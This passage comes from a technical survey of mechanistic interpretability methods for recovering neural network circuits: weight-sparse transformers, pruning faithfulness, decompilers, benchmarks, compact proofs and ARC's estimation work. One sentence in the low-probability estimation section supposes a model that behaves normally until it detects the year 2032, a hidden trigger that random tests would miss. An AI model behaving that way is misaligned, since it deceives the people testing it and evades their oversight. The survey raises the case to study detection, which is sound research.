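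All of these methods can also miss redundant connections. In the example, the loss is flat in the weights from $x_1$ to $h_1$ and $h_2$, because small changes to them leave $r$ unchanged. A sampler would detect these weights only if it let their sum fall from 2 to below 1, which would take it outside the region where predictions stay the same. The first-layer heads in Pythia-1B pose a similar problem, since ablating all eight together does far more damage than the separate ablations suggest. Changes in the heads' summed curvature tracked changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but not in their joint effect (0.03).

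### Whether these methods intervene

A susceptibility uses samples of nearby weights to predict the response to a change in the data. Computing it doesn't actually change the data, which would look like an intervention from outside the network. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) notes that this prediction is an average over samples, not the result of further training, and that the framework leaves open whether the response is reproducible. Wang and colleagues did retrain and got similar results over five runs, but retraining produces a different network whose circuits may differ from the original's.

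Sampling nearby weights is harder to distinguish from intervening, because each sample is an altered network. Ji and colleagues show that Khemais's equivalence between editing weights and editing activations holds for any change to one component's weights, so sampling amounts to making many small, random interventions. It still has practical advantages over ordinary patching, since nobody has to choose a replacement value or guess which components belong together.

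Methods that use only derivatives at the trained weights more plausibly avoid interventions. Loss landscape decomposition learns its subnetworks this way, although Chrisman and colleagues then tested the subnetworks by changing the weights. Curvature can also be calculated from derivatives, as Turner and colleagues do in their effectiveness score for virtual weights. Like attribution patching, these methods describe only the effects of very small changes.

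## Networks built or trained so that their wiring can be read

Every method so far analyzes a network produced by ordinary training. Another strategy is to change the network so that the weighted graph between its own units is simple enough to understand. Bilinear layers, for example, remove a nonlinear function. Other designs remove most of the connections, or start from a known program and find weights that implement it.

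### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually during training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also limited how many activations could be nonzero.

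Each neuron in such a model reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Individual coordinates have no special meaning in an ordinary transformer, but they can become meaningful units here because rotating the stream would make the zero weights nonzero.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they learned an on/off switch for every node by minimising the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. A node that is off stays at its average activation. They took the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. At the same task loss, these circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those from a dense model (one with no weights forced to zero) that predicts text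 about as well.

One model's circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark the model writes.

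Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If the signal is 1 at each bracket, two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two in 100 tokens average only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close the outer list when a nested list was very long. It did fail, even without pruning, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting an unexpected failure is much better evidence for a circuit than only reproducing the answers it was selected to reproduce.

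The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Widening a sparse model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits. But Gao and colleagues haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

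### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

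Drori then tried pruning on a nonsense task. The original task was to continue prompts such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning must have created the behaviour by removing selected nodes.

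The circuits for real tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attends back to the name. In the pruned circuit, that head attends to all tokens equally, and the circuit works only because the nodes the head copies from respond only to names. Pruning also changed what some nodes represent. One node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned circuit.

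Another test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori pruned on sentences about two people of opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right 81% of the time when the genders were the same, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that used only the shortcut.

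Drori concludes that the pruning is at fault and that the results are little evidence for or against sparse training itself. His version was also more prone to such errors because he set removed nodes to zero to get smaller circuits. He later thought that setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have been more faithful. With averages, the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which an irrelevant node may take any value it has on other inputs. A commenter on Drori's post recommends removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of nodes, as the newer forms of parameter decomposition do.

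### Describing single weights

Pruning also requires choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this by examining when each weight matters across ordinary text. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero and found the tokens where the predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules for these tokens, written as short Python functions. One rule is true when the current token is "import" or "from".

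To test a rule $f$, they measured the rise in loss when the weight is missing everywhere ($\Delta$), when it is present only where the rule is true ($\Delta_f$), and when it is present only where the rule is false ($\Delta_{\neg f}$). The score is

$$\min\!\left(1-\frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta},\ \frac{\Delta_{\neg f}}{\Delta}\right).$$

If the three rises are 0.0010, 0.0001 and 0.0008, the score is 0.8, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.8. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true for at most half of all tokens.

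Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's main result is that 12% to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description of their use. Their detailed results show how much this rate depends on the strictness of the test. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rules, on new text, and reliably over ten further samples of new text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably |
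|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, so they provide the fairest comparison. Single weights in dense models usually have smaller effects, which are harder to describe reliably, but the sparse models also did better when the weights compared had similar-sized effects.

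The rates may understate how many weights can be reliably described, because the rules can only refer to nearby tokens. The score of one weight in the string-closing circuit rose from −0.98 to 0.83 when rules could look back up to eight tokens instead of using only the current one. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description, so the rules are far from a readable map of the whole network.

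### Sparse neurons and sparse transcoders

One can also make a network's activity sparse and leave its weights dense. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active on any token. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a language model could tell which texts activated them with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for the neurons of a dense model with the same loss. Circuits for single predictions typically needed about 12 neurons. Sparse activity makes the graph's nodes easier to interpret, but it doesn't limit the number of possible edges between them.

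Sparsely connected transcoders do limit the edges, and they can be trained for an existing model. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (Drori, writing as jacobcd52, 2025) describes training transcoders together with a mask that switches each virtual weight on or off for all inputs. The training rewards accurate reconstruction of the model's activations and penalises the number of connections. Unlike measures based on how often two features are active together, this mask can keep a connection through which one feature always suppresses another.

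In the first results, on Pythia-70M, many connections made sense, but a large share of the features never became active. A feature for capitalised words after "of" had 169 incoming connections, most of them from features that respond to "of" in different contexts. A single "of" feature might have replaced all of those features. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model, so it doesn't explain them.

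A sparse replacement may not show how the original works, either. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes that removing one virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the original weights. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model that computes logical functions, the transcoders replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step computations that gave the same results. A penalty on connections might even encourage this, because skipping a step can reduce the number of connections.

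### Compiled transformers and decompilers

The surest way to know a network's circuit is to write it. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One operation selects positions and another averages values over them, as attention does, while others work on each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, a RASP program can compute the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "x a x b", it returns 1, ½, ⅔ and ½. Gao and colleagues' model learned the same calculation for brackets.

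In 2023, Lindner and colleagues introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that they proposed using the compiled models to check whether interpretability tools give correct explanations, since the mechanism is known in advance.

Compiled models can also be used to train a decompiler. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated a large set of RASP programs with their compiled weights, then trained a model to recover the programs from the weights. It reproduced over 30% of the test programs exactly, and over 70% of the programs it produced did the same thing as the originals. For this narrow class of networks, then, a tool exists that can recover a whole algorithm from the weights without probes, interventions or recordings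 of activity.

There is little reason to expect a decompiler trained on Tracr models to work on ordinary trained networks. Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, so its models have no superposition. Training a similar decompiler for ordinary language models would also require many such models whose programs are already known.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) shows that a transformer like GPT-2 can be translated into a RASP-like program with exactly the same outputs, if normalisation is treated as linear. In small models trained on formal problems, the method found simple programs in models that generalised to longer inputs than they had trained on. But an exact translation of a large language model could be as complicated as its weights, so the difficult step is simplifying the program. Friedman and colleagues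 (2023) avoided that step by constraining a transformer during training so that it could be converted into a readable program afterwards.

### Do readable networks explain ordinary ones?

Weight-sparse models currently need too much compute to be used in place of dense models, so much of their value depends on whether dense models work in similar ways. The shared failure on long lists suggests that some do. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models tend to find the same tokens difficult, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different starting points. Neither result is conclusive, because different mechanisms can produce similar mistakes.

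Korznikov and colleagues tested the idea that dense networks are compressed versions of sparse ones. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse blocks. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what activated a typical dense neuron. One dense neuron combined signals for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This shows how compression can produce polysemantic neurons, but it can't show that ordinary training does so, because the dense block was trained to imitate a sparse one.

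Gao and colleagues' more direct proposal is to train a sparse model alongside a particular dense one, with "bridges" between them. Before each attention and MLP block, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. During training, hybrids that begin in one model and finish in the other must also match the dense model's predictions. The two models can then differ in how they compute each block, but much less in what passes between blocks.

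They tested this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they changed a coordinate that represents the type of quotation mark, then used the bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply, although the string had opened with a double one. A similar change to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the bridge can find directions the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes those signals through the same connections.

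Another approach is to make an existing model sparser. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to every attention link between two tokens. The gate is open with probability $\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors and $\sigma$ maps their dot product to a value between 0 and 1. They then trained the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its loss below a target.

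| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention links still used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Circuits in the sparser models had up to 100 times fewer edges between components. This is the most practical of these methods, because it works on a 7-billion-parameter model with little loss in performance. However, it leaves the MLPs dense, and the extra training may change how the model does a task.

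A circuit's behavior can change even when all its parts remain. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) reports that removing 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons left all 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit in place. But the heads that normally promote the right name now worked against it, and accuracy fell to 17.7%. Unlike Draye and colleagues, Faumi didn't retrain the model to recover its performance, so this is a harsher change.

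### Does sparse wiring replace ablation?

Setting weights to zero during training is part of building the network, so it is not an intervention on a finished one. The trained network is a weighted graph with far fewer edges, which researchers can read from the model's files as usual.

But most of what researchers have learned from these graphs still came from interventions. Gao and colleagues' pruning is a large, automated ablation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ablate every weight they describe, and Korznikov and colleagues rank neurons by ablation. Training the bridges also requires interventions, because the hybrid runs insert one model's activations into the other.

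Gao and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually trace circuits by following the edges directly, without choosing a task first. The string-closing circuit is a promising case because its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, few enough for a person to inspect them all. The circuit uses nine of these edges. The circuit for nested lists is much harder to trace. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified description have another 1,217.

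## What a sufficient method would have to do

Gao and colleagues trained their models to be readable. To recover the full circuit topology of an ordinary network, a method would have to meet seven requirements, each of which comes from a failure of some existing method.

1. It must derive its units from the network. Researchers who look only for concepts they already have can miss what a network does. As Sharkey and colleagues note, a small transformer trained on modular addition used a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect.
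2. It must give the conditions under which each edge acts. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, while a virtual weight leaves out the attention patterns and gates that change its effect.
3. It must separate working connections from interference. In Turner and colleagues' small model, the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes a token that never follows it.
4. It must account for everything it leaves out, including how the omitted parts combine. Yan and colleagues could replace one matrix of GPT-2 small with little loss, but the errors accumulated when they replaced all 48.
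5. It must hold on inputs that nobody used to build it, and when someone removes several parts at once. Many of Drori's pruned circuits relied on a shortcut that the full model doesn't use, and GPT-2 small's backup heads reveal their role only after other heads are gone.
6. It must give a unique graph, up to stated symmetries. Mahale got thousands of different circuits from one tool, one model and one task.
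7. It must run on models of the size that people use. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler recovers whole programs from weights, but only from small compiled networks.

### Requirements that conflict

A unique graph is harder to find when the method also has to derive the units. The more freedom a method has in choosing units, the more graphs fit the same network, and Sutter and colleagues showed that with no limits on that choice, any algorithm fits the network. Using neurons as the units removes most of this freedom, but it assumes that neurons are the right units. Preferring sparse units is a compromise, but the graph is then unique only relative to that preference, which has to be justified.

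Leaving out interference conflicts with accounting for everything, because interference weights can change the output. A graph could satisfy both requirements by listing the working connections and bounding the total effect of the rest. For example, the bound might be that the omitted weights never change any token's probability by more than 0.01. None of the candidates provides such a bound yet.

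Making a graph robust to removals makes it larger. Bushnaq and colleagues' graph grew from six pieces to 150 when it had to withstand the most damaging removals. A method therefore has to specify which removals its graph covers. Giving full conditions for every edge is also infeasible in a large network, because there are far too many joint effects to list.

### How the candidates compare

The table gives a judgement on each group of methods as it stands in late 2026.

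| Requirement | Statistics of activity | Raw weights | Neurons | Parameter decomposition | Loss response | Sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derives its units | Partly: learned features depend on the data | Partly: singular vectors, but too few per head | No: takes them as given | Yes: learns the pieces | Partly: one method finds subnetworks | Partly: makes the given units cleaner |
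| Gives conditions for edges | No: averages over inputs | Partly: exact for single bilinear layers | Partly: gates are explicit, attention is frozen | Partly: one prompt at a time | No: finds groups, not arrows | Partly: some weights have short rules |
| Separates interference | No: unconnected units can correlate | No: the same matrix fits both cases | No: neurons share the stream too | Partly: pieces probably interfere as well | Partly: curvature shows which weights matter | Partly: most connections are zero |
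| Accounts for the rest | No: missing units create false edges | Yes: includes every weight | Partly: descriptions omit weak activations | Partly: keeps a remainder but gives no guarantee | No: large errors on real models | Yes, but only for the sparse model |
| Holds on new inputs and joint removals | No: recordings don't determine the effects | Yes, if nobody filters the weights | Partly: circuits transfer to rewordings only | Partly: strong attacks still succeed | No: covers small changes only | Partly: pruning can create shortcuts |
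| Is unique | No: different wirings give the same recordings | Yes, once the units are fixed | Yes, for the nodes | Unknown: the count is stable, the pieces may not be | Unknown: similar groups in a few small models | Partly: the wiring is fixed, pruned circuits vary |
| Runs at scale | Partly: recording is easy, testing groups is not | Partly: far too many products to read | Partly: too many edges per token | Not yet: weak results on larger models | Partly: sampling gets unreliable | No: training needs too much compute |

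The raw weights do best on accuracy, completeness and uniqueness, but only because they are the network. A copy of the network would get a perfect score on any test that measures only correct predictions, so a useful test must also limit the size of the graph or the computation needed to use it.

### Whether only interventions can validate a graph

Suppose a method produced a graph without interventions. The obvious way to check an edge is to change the sender and see whether the receiver changes. If no other test exists, verifying the graph still requires interventions.

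This dependence is tolerable if researchers can validate the method on some networks and then trust it on others. They could also check a random sample of edges. If 1,000 sampled edges all pass, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the edges are false. But in a graph with ten million edges, up to about 30,000 could still be false. Checking the listed edges one by one also can't reveal missing edges or joint effects.

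Interventions also disagree with one another, which is more troubling. Patching and ablation gave opposite results in some of Khemais's networks, so when a graph fails a test, the test may be wrong. Researchers have tried three other standards of proof: networks whose circuits they already know, mathematical guarantees, and estimates of a network's behaviour computed from its weights.

### Networks with known circuits

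Compiled Tracr models have known circuits but unrealistic weights. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits while keeping their weights more like those of ordinary networks. 85 of the circuits came from Tracr programs, and the other was a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit.

They started from interchange intervention training, which turns the test used in causal abstraction into a training goal. Researchers assign each variable in a known program to a component of the transformer, then penalise the transformer during training whenever patching a variable and patching its component lead to different outputs.

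The transformer can still pass every such test if one unassigned component adds $x$ to the output and another subtracts $x$, although both components affect the output. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also patched the unassigned components during training and penalised any change in the output. Components outside the intended circuit often affected the answer with the original technique, but hardly did with the stricter one.

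In a comparison of five circuit-discovery methods on 16 of the models, ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which nodes to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier tests on circuits that people had worked out by hand hadn't shown a clear difference between the two. The gradient method EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

However, these circuits are "known" only because the models pass one kind of intervention, so the test is built with the same circularity. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of patching them, some components outside the circuits affected the output. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable. An unassigned component can also add a constant to the output without penalty. The models are also very small, each performs only one task, and the nodes are whole attention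 heads and MLPs, so the benchmark can't show whether a method works under superposition.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, mostly measure something else. Their benchmark uses ordinary language models, whose true circuits nobody knows, and scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour when everything outside it is patched. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, one of the scores is

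$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1\big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk,$$

where 0 is best. Since counterfactual patching is the yardstick, a method that looks for edges with the same kind of patching has an advantage. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching scored 0.03 when it used counterfactual inputs and 0.28 when it used average activations.

The benchmark includes one model with a known circuit, trained in the manner of InterpBench. There, the score is the probability of ranking a true edge above a false one:

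| Method | Score on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG (activations version) | 0.81 |
| Edge attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual inputs | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

When methods are scored against a known circuit, the advantage of counterfactual inputs disappears, and information flow routes, which use no interventions, come close to the gradient methods. On the 11 combinations of task and model scored by patching, information flow routes did worse than the leading gradient method every time, and twice did worse than random. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may be why it did badly on the known circuit. A single model isn't conclusive, but the results show that how methods are scored can change which ones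 look good.

### Compact proofs

A mathematical proof can test an explanation without any intervention on the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation into a procedure $C$ that reads a model's weights and returns a number $b$. They prove that for every model of the same design,

$$b=C(\text{weights})\le\text{accuracy over all inputs}.$$

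If the explanation is wrong for a particular model, the guarantee is still valid but weak, so the explanation can come from interventions, from reading weights or from a guess. A good explanation gives a strong guarantee from a short calculation.

The models are 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They do this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. The table gives the average guarantee and the approximate number of arithmetic operations for three kinds of proof.

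| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Use the separation into attention and copying | 95.31% | $2^{25}$ |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |

The middle proof takes about four million times fewer operations than checking every sequence. It relies on a theorem about sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For a sequence such as 5, 9, 3, 7, the proof checks sequences made of 9, 7 and copies of either 5 or 3. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right, so there is no need to check 5 and 3 together. The shortest proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number, but its guarantee is weaker because this is only an approximation.

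Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", because it assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible values. In the earlier example network, suppose the explanation is the two-edge circuit through $h_1$, and we know only that $h_2$ and $r$ lie between 0 and 1. When $x_1=1$, the output could be anything from 0 to 2 (ignoring $h_3$, which never fires), so the circuit guarantees nothing useful. Including the behavior of $h_2$ and $r$ in the explanation raises the guarantee to 100%. Proofs therefore reveal missing backups that we would overlook by comparing outputs. But they don't select a single graph, because an explanation that treats $h_1+h_2-r$ as one unit gives the same guarantee.

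*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it, and cites later work by Jaburi and colleagues, among others. The main obstacle is leftover error. In Gross and colleagues' models, the matrix that determines attention between tokens is very close to rank one. But it is a product of several matrices, and when the researchers simplified each factor separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error estimate was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless.

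The score also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. For one simplification, a cruder way of limiting the error lowered the guarantee from 63% to 0.0003%, although the explanation was the same. A low guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a high one is strong evidence for it. The models also had no MLPs, and errors would accumulate over many more layers in a large language model. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

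### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, has been developing such estimates. In its view, an explanation of a network is whatever lets an algorithm deduce the network's average behaviour from its structure. The usual way to find that average is to run the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, conjectures that with a suitable explanation, no longer than roughly the network itself, deduction can always do at least as well. Running $N$ inputs gives an average squared error of

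$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[M(x)]}{N},$$

where $M(x)$ is the network's output. The deduced estimate must be at least as accurate with about the same amount of computation.

ARC requires a single explanation to give good estimates for many randomly chosen versions of the question, which prevents the explanation from simply stating the answer. But the explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, so a method could meet ARC's requirement without producing a map that a person could use.

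Knowing a network's structure helps most with rare events. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities with about three million runs, then multiply them to get $10^{-18}$. Without that knowledge, it would take about $10^{18}$ runs to see the event once. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests would probably miss this change in behavior, and so would a circuit graph validated only on random inputs.

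ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) compute how the weights transform the distribution of inputs, one layer at a time, without running the network. For a neuron with weights 3 and 4 and two independent standard normal inputs, the weighted sum is normal with standard deviation 5, so the neuron's average activation after ReLU is $5/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 1.99$. In later layers the activations are correlated and no longer normal, so the algorithm also tracks their covariances and higher-order relationships, called cumulants.

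Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, their method takes less time than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, their best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. For rare events in a four-layer network, an algorithm using as much compute as 5,695 runs had a relative error under 30%, even at probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

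But the method works because random weights, unlike trained ones, have no structure to find. Wu and colleagues expect that a method for trained networks would have to separate structure from randomness, probably with access to the training history. A public contest organised by ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd also started with random networks, because the organisers consider trained ones "remarkably hard". The contest's second phase closed on 17 October 2026 and used random networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

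ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how hard trained networks are to explain. It is a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's researchers fully explained a network with 10 parameters and predicted its error rate of about 1 in 13,000. They think they more or less understand one with 32 parameters. They have not yet managed to explain the next one they studied in depth, which has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons.

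Researchers at ARC found part of the circuit of a network with only 16 hidden nodes by reading its weights. One neuron, for example, holds roughly the largest number so far, excluding the latest. But they explained only five neurons this way, and most of the other 11 have denser connections. Anyone can draw the network's complete weighted graph, yet nobody at ARC could use it to estimate the network's accuracy in a way that competes with sampling. This is strong evidence that knowing every edge between the native units is not enough to understand a network.

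Estimation avoids the circularity because researchers check the estimate against ordinary runs of the network. However, two different graphs can imply the same average output, so a good estimate supports a graph only if the graph was needed to compute the estimate. The support grows as the same graph predicts more quantities.

### An experiment a candidate would have to pass

A convincing experiment would combine these standards and set the passing thresholds in advance. The method would receive a network's weights and recordings of ordinary runs, but could not alter any internal quantity, even during training. It would have to return the circuit's units, the edges between them with the conditions under which each edge holds, and an upper bound on the effect of anything it omitted.

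The experiment would begin with 100 small transformers whose builders know the circuits. Each would use shared parts to perform several tasks, and contain redundant connections, a dormant backup and an edge that matters only on rare inputs. To avoid relying on one kind of intervention, the builders would train half of the models as in InterpBench. They would write the weights of the other half by hand, then compress the residual stream so that features overlap. A reasonable pass mark would be finding 95% of the true edges, with no more than 5% of the reported edges false. Two runs of the method from different random starting points should also give the same graph, apart from the stated symmetries.

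The next test would be ARC's 432-parameter network, whose circuit nobody knows. Using only the graph, an algorithm would have to estimate the network's accuracy at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. To rule out a lucky guess, ARC proposes adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the squared error over the altered networks. Each altered network is a new problem for the estimator, and nobody needs to compare its internal activity with the original's.

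Finally, the method would map a language model that people use. After seeing the graph, a rival team would choose 1,000 interventions, half at random and half to make the graph's predictions fail. Some would remove several components at once, on kinds of text not used to build the graph. The graph would have to predict each result with, say, a hundredth of the computation needed to run the altered model, which rules out submitting a copy of the network. This last test uses interventions, but only to check the finished graph.
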